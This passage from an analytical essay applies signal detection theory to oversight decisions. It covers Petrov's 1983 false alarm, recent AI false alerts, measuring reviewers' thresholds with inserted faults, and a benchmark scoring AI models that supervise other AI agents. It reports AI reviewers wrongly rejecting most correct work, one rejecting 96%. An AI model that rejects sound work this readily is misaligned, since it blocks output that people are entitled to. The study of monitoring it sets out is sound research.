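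Petrov was also far removed from the decision to retaliate. Podvig writes that once the computer classified a signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, especially if there was more than one missile. At least three command levels stood above Petrov's: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If none had, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command.

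He states the automatic forwarding more firmly here than in 2000, when he and his co-authors called it only possible. Chatham House also treats the forwarding as unsettled, but agrees that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack.

Some evidence suggests the danger was greater. The American nuclear-security expert Bruce Blair believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, quotes a 1989 update to an American intelligence estimate, which "cannot rule out" that the Soviets might attack NATO pre-emptively in a crisis. Podvig's reassurance does not apply to a pre-emptive attack, which would not have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. However, an American agency's failure to rule out such an attack is weak evidence that it would have happened,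 and an attack prompted by five satellite detections is a narrower possibility still.

If Podvig is right, both of Petrov's possible mistakes were much less dangerous than he thought. Endorsing a false alert would very rarely have led to a launch, since other people would have checked it and Soviet missiles would have stayed in place until something exploded. Dismissing a real attack would have mattered less because the alarm was already on its way to the General Staff, the radars would soon have detected the warheads, and the Soviet Union had planned to retaliate after being hit anyway. The table gives invented penalties for both accounts, again counting a war started by mistake as 1,000,000.

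| | Popular account | Podvig's account, small cost of delay | Podvig's account, larger cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an endorsed false alert leads to a launch | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of endorsing a false alert | 500,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of dismissing a real attack | 100,000 | 50 | 300 |
| How likely the alert must be false before he should reject it | 17% | 33% | 75% |

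The claim that Petrov prevented a war depends on the first row. His answer removed an even chance of war in the popular account, but only a remote one in Podvig's. Even a remote chance can matter, because if a war would kill 100 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

Whether Petrov should have rejected the warning depends on how much harm a wrong rejection would have done relative to a wrong confirmation. Podvig's correction does not settle this, because it reduces both harms. If his rejection would have delayed the preliminary command only slightly, he was right to reject the warning at even odds. If the delay mattered more, he needed to be 75% sure the warning was false, and at 50% confirming it would have been the better choice. Leaving the decision to better-informed people at higher levels looks more reasonable on Podvig's account than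 on the popular one.

However, Petrov did not base his decision on Podvig's payoffs. He told the BBC that nobody would have been able to correct his mistake. Podvig acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov did not know either.

### A penalty that did not deter him

Petrov's description of his incentives closely resembles the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which a person incurs an extra penalty for a mistake made against a machine's recommendation. If he had passed the warning on, he said, "nobody would have said a word against it". Rejecting it exposed him to blame. Podvig adds that the satellites' designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers, so contradicting them took courage. Petrov overrode the system anyway, which shows that such a penalty does not always stop an operator from doing so.

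The payoff model predicts that a personal penalty would barely have affected Petrov's decision. How far a penalty moves the threshold depends on its size relative to the other consequences the operator cares about, and Petrov believed that he might be deciding whether a nuclear war took place. In the popular account's column, adding a personal penalty of 1,000 for dismissing a real attack raises his threshold only from 16.7% to 16.8%. He might also not have lived to face a tribunal. The plant operator weighs an awkward meeting against a damaged vessel, so the same penalty can change her decision completely, and Petrov's case is little evidence of how a penalty would affect her.

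The reprimand fits the model better. Petrov faced an inquiry even though his override was needed, just as the plant operator faces one after every stop. The inquiry came too late to affect his choice that night. It might have affected the next officer's choice, but there is no record of how his colleagues responded.

Petrov's distrust of the equipment is a more serious challenge to the usual view of the cry-wolf effect, which treats lost trust as a hazard. His distrust made him less willing to believe a false alert, and he was right, given what he knew, to lower his estimate of the system's accuracy. The 12 satellite failures were only indirect evidence, because a satellite that stops working is more likely to miss an attack than to report a false one. They mainly showed that the programme was immature. His weeks of debugging the computer were more relevant, since the computer produced the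 rating he had to judge.

That experience may mean he had better sensitivity than his colleagues and not just a different threshold. Petrov thought that anyone else on his team would have raised the alarm, because the others were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education. An engineer may be more sensitive to signs of a faulty computer, and someone less used to taking orders may have a lower threshold for going against them, but we can't separate these two effects from a single decision.

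### Why one good outcome proves little

A correct answer does not show that the decision was good. If the odds really were even, Petrov would have been right half the time by tossing a coin. An officer with a d′ of 0, who dismissed every warning of nuclear attack without looking at the screen, would have been right that night and throughout the Cold War, since no such attack took place.

The case is also famous because it ended well. An officer who dismissed a real attack would illustrate the opposite lesson, and officers who accepted a false warning that somebody else then caught are easy to forget. Sweeney describes two American examples. In 1960, radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack while the Soviet leader was in New York. In 1979, computer errors produced a warning of 2,200 incoming missiles, and the United States prepared its bombers before radar and satellite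 reports showed that nothing was coming. Neither case depended on one well-known officer's refusal. They support Podvig's view that a false warning usually has to get past several other checks, though they involve the American system rather than the Soviet one.

The right comparison would include every serious warning, who saw it, what they reported and what their superiors did next. Most of the Soviet part of that record is missing, so nobody can tell whether Petrov was an unusual officer or an ordinary one whose name became public.

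### Two recent false warnings

Armed police responded to a false alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though reviewers had quickly rejected it. On 20 October 2025 the school system's AI gun detector, Omnilert, flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that four teenagers sued in November 2026, alleging that officers held them at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them.

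The principal had not seen the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, and that zooming in on the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required the police. The principal's response was the reverse of a cry-wolf effect, since this alert still reached the police despite all the unneeded ones before it.

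Kenwood also shows why extra recipients do not always make a system safer. On Podvig's account, several Soviet command levels would have had to accept the warning before anything happened. If four levels each had a 20% chance of accepting a false alert and judged independently, all four would accept it about once in 600 cases. In practice they would share the same satellite data, so all four would accept a false alert more often than that. At Kenwood, one person who missed the cancellation was enough to bring the police. If 15 recipients each had a 1% chance of missing it, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did.

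The stakes in the other case were closer to Petrov's. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' summary, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of the four anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war".

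The analyst missed an override that somebody further along made, and Podvig expects the same would have happened in 1983 if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. But the override came late. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that military planes were already in the air. He calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, meaning excessive trust in a machine's output, but acknowledges that we don't know how the analyst used the chatbot. We also don't know how the officials found the error. They may have had better evidence than the analyst, or they may have demanded more of the same evidence.

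## Measuring an operator's threshold and lowering it

Unlike Petrov's single decision, a large set of decisions can be used to separate sensitivity from threshold, but the number of overrides alone is not enough. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 outputs from the same AI system, 100 of which are faulty, and each reviewer overrides 200 outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs overridden, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
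| Sound outputs overridden, out of 9,900 | 120 | 190 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | −1.28 |
| z(F) | −2.25 | −2.07 |

As before, H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer overrides, F is the share of sound outputs that she overrides, and c is how far her threshold is from the midpoint between the two averages.

Reviewer A: d′ = 0.84 + 2.25 = 3.1 and c = −½(0.84 − 2.25) = 0.7

Reviewer B: d′ = −1.28 + 2.07 = 0.8 and c = −½(−1.28 − 2.07) = 1.7

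With the chemical plant's penalties of 100 for a miss and 1 for an unnecessary override, the total penalty is 2,120 for A's mistakes and 9,190 for B's. It would be 10,000 with no reviewer.

A demands stronger evidence than B before overriding, even though B's c is much larger. The likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is the number to compare with β*, is exp(d′ × c), or about 9 for A and 4 for B. B's cut-off is also slightly lower, at 2.07 standard deviations above the average sound output compared with 2.25 for A. Her c is larger because it is measured from the midpoint between the average sound and average faulty outputs. That midpoint is lower for B because faulty outputs look more like sound ones to her.

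B mainly needs better evidence. If she lowered her threshold to the organization's β* of 0.99, she would catch 66 faults but override about 3,480 sound outputs, at a total cost of 6,900. If she kept her cut-off but had A's sensitivity, she would catch 85 faults with the same 190 unnecessary overrides, and the cost would fall to about 1,720.

### Inserting known faults

An employer normally sees the 200 overrides but not the faults the reviewer missed. Inspecting the overrides shows which ones were needed, but finding the missed faults would mean rechecking the other 9,800 outputs. It takes less work to insert known faults among the ordinary outputs and use the share the reviewer catches as H. The employer can calculate F from the ordinary outputs once somebody has inspected the overrides and removed the needed ones. Without that step, A's F would be measured as 2% instead of 1.2%, and her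 d′ as 2.9.

Small tests give very rough estimates. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives the example of an observer who says "yes" on 10 of 14 signal trials and 4 of 14 noise trials. The estimated d′ is 1.13, but the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to above 2. An observer with nearly the same d′ but a much lower threshold, who says "yes" on 13 signal trials and 9 noise trials, has an even wider interval, which includes zero.

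The usual approximation shows how many faults to insert:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

Here n₁ is the number of inserted faults, n₀ the number of sound outputs, and φ the height of the standard normal curve. With 50 faults and 1,000 sound outputs, the margin of error is about 0.45 for A's d′ and 0.5 for B's, small enough to distinguish them easily. The margin for c is half as wide. An 80% chance of detecting a half-unit rise in A's d′ after training requires more data, about 150 faults and 5,000 sound outputs before training and the same number of each afterward.

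If a reviewer catches every inserted fault, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (n₁ + 1)

Catching 20 faults out of 20 then gives a d′ of 4.2 at A's false-alarm rate, and catching 5 out of 5 gives 3.6. Another common correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of trials. *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* used this correction, and the highest possible d′ was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another because the number of trials differed. An employer should therefore compare near-perfect reviewers only on tests of the same length.

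Inserted faults also raise the base rate, which can lower the threshold the employer wants to measure. Adding 50 faults to the 10,000 outputs lowers the odds against a fault from 99:1 to 66:1, and a reviewer like A who adjusted fully to the new rate would lower her cut-off by 0.13 standard deviations. Adding them to 1,000 outputs lowers the odds to 16.5:1 and would lower her cut-off by almost 0.6 standard deviations.

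Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this kind of effect in breast-cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

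| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

I calculated d′ and c from the pooled rates.

The difference in d′ could be chance, but the shift in c is larger than chance would readily explain. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being tested from the effect of the higher cancer rate. Either way, a laboratory score would have greatly understated how likely these radiologists were to miss a cancer at work.

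Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of real bags, partly to measure screeners' performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fakes. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes placed in bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws may score well on the fakes but still miss real weapons.

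At many airports, EU rules send screeners who catch too few fakes for retraining. Because a score based only on hits rewards a low threshold, the employer needs the false-alarm rate too, but even d′ doesn't fully solve the problem. When Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed results from 31 screeners who had been told to flag bags more readily, d′ fell although the task was the same. A measure that allows the two curves to have different widths stayed constant:

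d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by that for bags with a threat. They recommend reporting d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′ for X-ray screening. For reviewers A and B, that value of s gives 2.5 and −0.3. The ranking is the same, but a negative score for B is implausible, so an employer should estimate s for the task at hand, for example from reviewers' confidence ratings.

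An AI model may also refuse to plant faults in its own output. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied.

### How much the operator's input matters

Douer and Meyer measure how far a person's input determines the final action. In its simplest form, their measure is

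responsibility = uncertainty about the action once the machine's recommendation is known / uncertainty about the action beforehand

Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Suppose the AI recommends approval in half of all cases and refusal in the other half, and a reviewer reverses 2% of each. Before the recommendation is known, the final action has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. After the recommendation is known, 0.14 of that 1 bit remains, so her responsibility is 14%.

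Reviewers A and B would both score 14%, because the measure reflects how often they change the outcome, not whether they are right to. A reviewer who ignored the AI and decided by coin toss would score 100%.

An operator who never overrides scores zero, whatever her formal authority, because the outcomes would be the same without her (Douer and Meyer, 2023, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*). A score of zero does not show that a penalty has deterred her. In the earlier model, even a fully rational person with the same costs as the machine's designers contributes less than 20% once the machine's d′ is more than double hers. The useful comparison is between her actual score and the score she would have if she made the best use of her evidence at the organization's costs.

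In the laboratory, people erred in the opposite direction. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* reports that participants who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a better system and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

### What each remedy changes

The table starts from the plant operator with a d′ of 2 and a personal penalty of 10 for each unnecessary override. It doesn't include the cost of the remedies.

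| Remedy | Change in the model | Failures caught | Organization's loss per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 5,740 |
| Remove the personal penalty | Her cost of an unnecessary override falls from 10 to 1 | 84% | 3,160 |
| Credit her with 100 for each needed override | The value of a needed override rises from 0 to 100 | 58% | 4,560 |
| Let her pause the process at a tenth of the cost of a stop | An unnecessary override costs her 1 and the organization 0.1 | 84% | 1,730 |
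| Give her better instruments | d′ rises from 2 to 3 | 77% | 2,430 |
| Withhold weak "all is well" messages | Her cost falls to 1 in borderline cases | 84% at best | 3,160 at best |

Removing the penalty is the most direct remedy, and airlines do this when they promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing. Such a promise will do less if a published count of overrides still puts pressure on managers. An employer also needs a way to judge overrides that turn out to be unnecessary. Douer and Meyer propose scoring an action by how its expected value, on the evidence available at the time, compares with that of the best action:

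reasonableness = exp(expected value of the action taken − expected value of the best action)

If the plant operator stops a controller that is working properly at 5 degrees of overshoot, half a degree too early, she scores 0.62. Her score depends on what she knew, not on how things turned out. However, doubling all the payoffs would lower her score for the same decision to 0.38, so an employer would have to fix the payoff scale in advance.

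Rewards work through the same ratio as penalties, but someone has to confirm that each rewarded override was needed. If the employer rewards every override, the operator gains by overriding controllers that are working properly. A very large reward for needed overrides also pushes her threshold too low.

A cheap, reversible pause wastes less than a stop when it is unnecessary, and it gives the operator less to fear. The table assumes that a pause protects the vessel as well as a stop does and that her penalty shrinks with the cost. If her manager complains as much about an unnecessary pause as about an unnecessary stop, she catches only 46% of failures and the organization loses about 5,410.

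Changing the payoffs would do less for the sluggish operator modelled earlier. If her employer removed the penalty, she would catch 52% of failures instead of 37%. Better evidence helps even if she keeps the same cut-off, but she has to receive the relevant cues in a form she can use. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI reviewers explained about 60% of their wrongful rejections by saying they could not tell which option a piece of evidence described. Adding labels eliminated that reason, though the more susceptible reviewers still rejected some correct work.

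A likelihood alarm gives graded warnings instead of a single on-off signal. When her personal penalty for a false alarm was 10, the lamp operator ignored her lamp because its likelihood ratio was only 9. Suppose the same lamp can show red, in 60% of failures and 2% of sound cases, or amber, in 30% of failures and 8% of sound cases. Red has a likelihood ratio of 30 and amber 3.75, so she stops the controller only on red. She catches 60% of failures instead of none, and the organization's loss falls from 10,000 to about 4,200.

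Tests of graded alarms have had mixed results. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz found in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) that these alarms could help people divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task. In their cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third alert level. An extra level helps only if it separates strong evidence from weak and the operator has time to use the distinction.

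McLaughlin and Spiess derived the last remedy in the table theoretically. To reach the figures shown, the machine would have to stay silent in about 15% of cases, and the operator's extra penalty would have to come entirely from contradicting it.

### A score that counts both errors

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores AI supervisors on the damage they prevent minus a penalty for interrupting. Each supervisor watches another AI agent handle refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with one of its own. It can intervene only once per run, and it doesn't know whether the run will fail.

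To score an intervention, the researchers restore the shop to its earlier state, apply the supervisor's action and let the agent finish five times. They repeat this with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from the supervisor's, so the supervisor gets no credit for a recovery the agent would have made anyway. They then deduct 5 percentage points for each intervention, needed or not. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

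| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs (of 62) | Interventions in good runs (of 25) | Gain in failing runs, points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol have identical hits and false alarms, and so the same d′ and c, but DeepSeek prevented much more damage. In failing runs, 81% of Sol's interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. Sol's also tended to come earlier. The agent could still make its original mistake afterward. Signal detection theory treats every needed override as equally good, but an operator also has to choose the right action at the right time.

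The ranking stays the same whether the penalty per intervention is 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, partly because 71% of the runs were heading for failure, which leaves few chances for false alarms. If only 1% were heading for failure, each supervisor behaved as before, and interventions in good runs did no harm beyond the penalty, GPT-6 Luna would gain about 0.3 points per run from preventing failures and lose about 1.6 to unnecessary interruptions. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would stay above zero, and only slightly. These estimates are based on a handful of false alarms, and a supervisor might intervene less if told that failures were rare.

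### When the threshold is too low

The most susceptible reviewer that Chen and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 96% of correct work. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were faulty, a reviewer with that error rate would reject about 9,500 sound ones. At the plant's costs, using it would be barely better than having no reviewer. If only 50 outputs were faulty, using it would cost almost twice as much as having no reviewer.

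Long tasks make a low threshold more disruptive because each step is another chance to stop. The runs that Canale and Soulis used had 17 checkpoints on average. The best false-alarm rate for the plant operator's single decision was 16%. If an operator stopped 16% of sound steps and her errors were independent, she would interrupt about 95% of sound 17-step jobs at least once.

Her threshold should be higher at each checkpoint because a failure is less likely to appear at any one of them. If 1% of jobs fail, and each failure shows up at only one of the 17 checkpoints, β* rises from about 1 to 17. With a d′ of 2, she would interrupt only one sound job in eight, but she would catch only 34% of failures. To catch more without constant stoppages, she needs better evidence or a less disruptive way to intervene.
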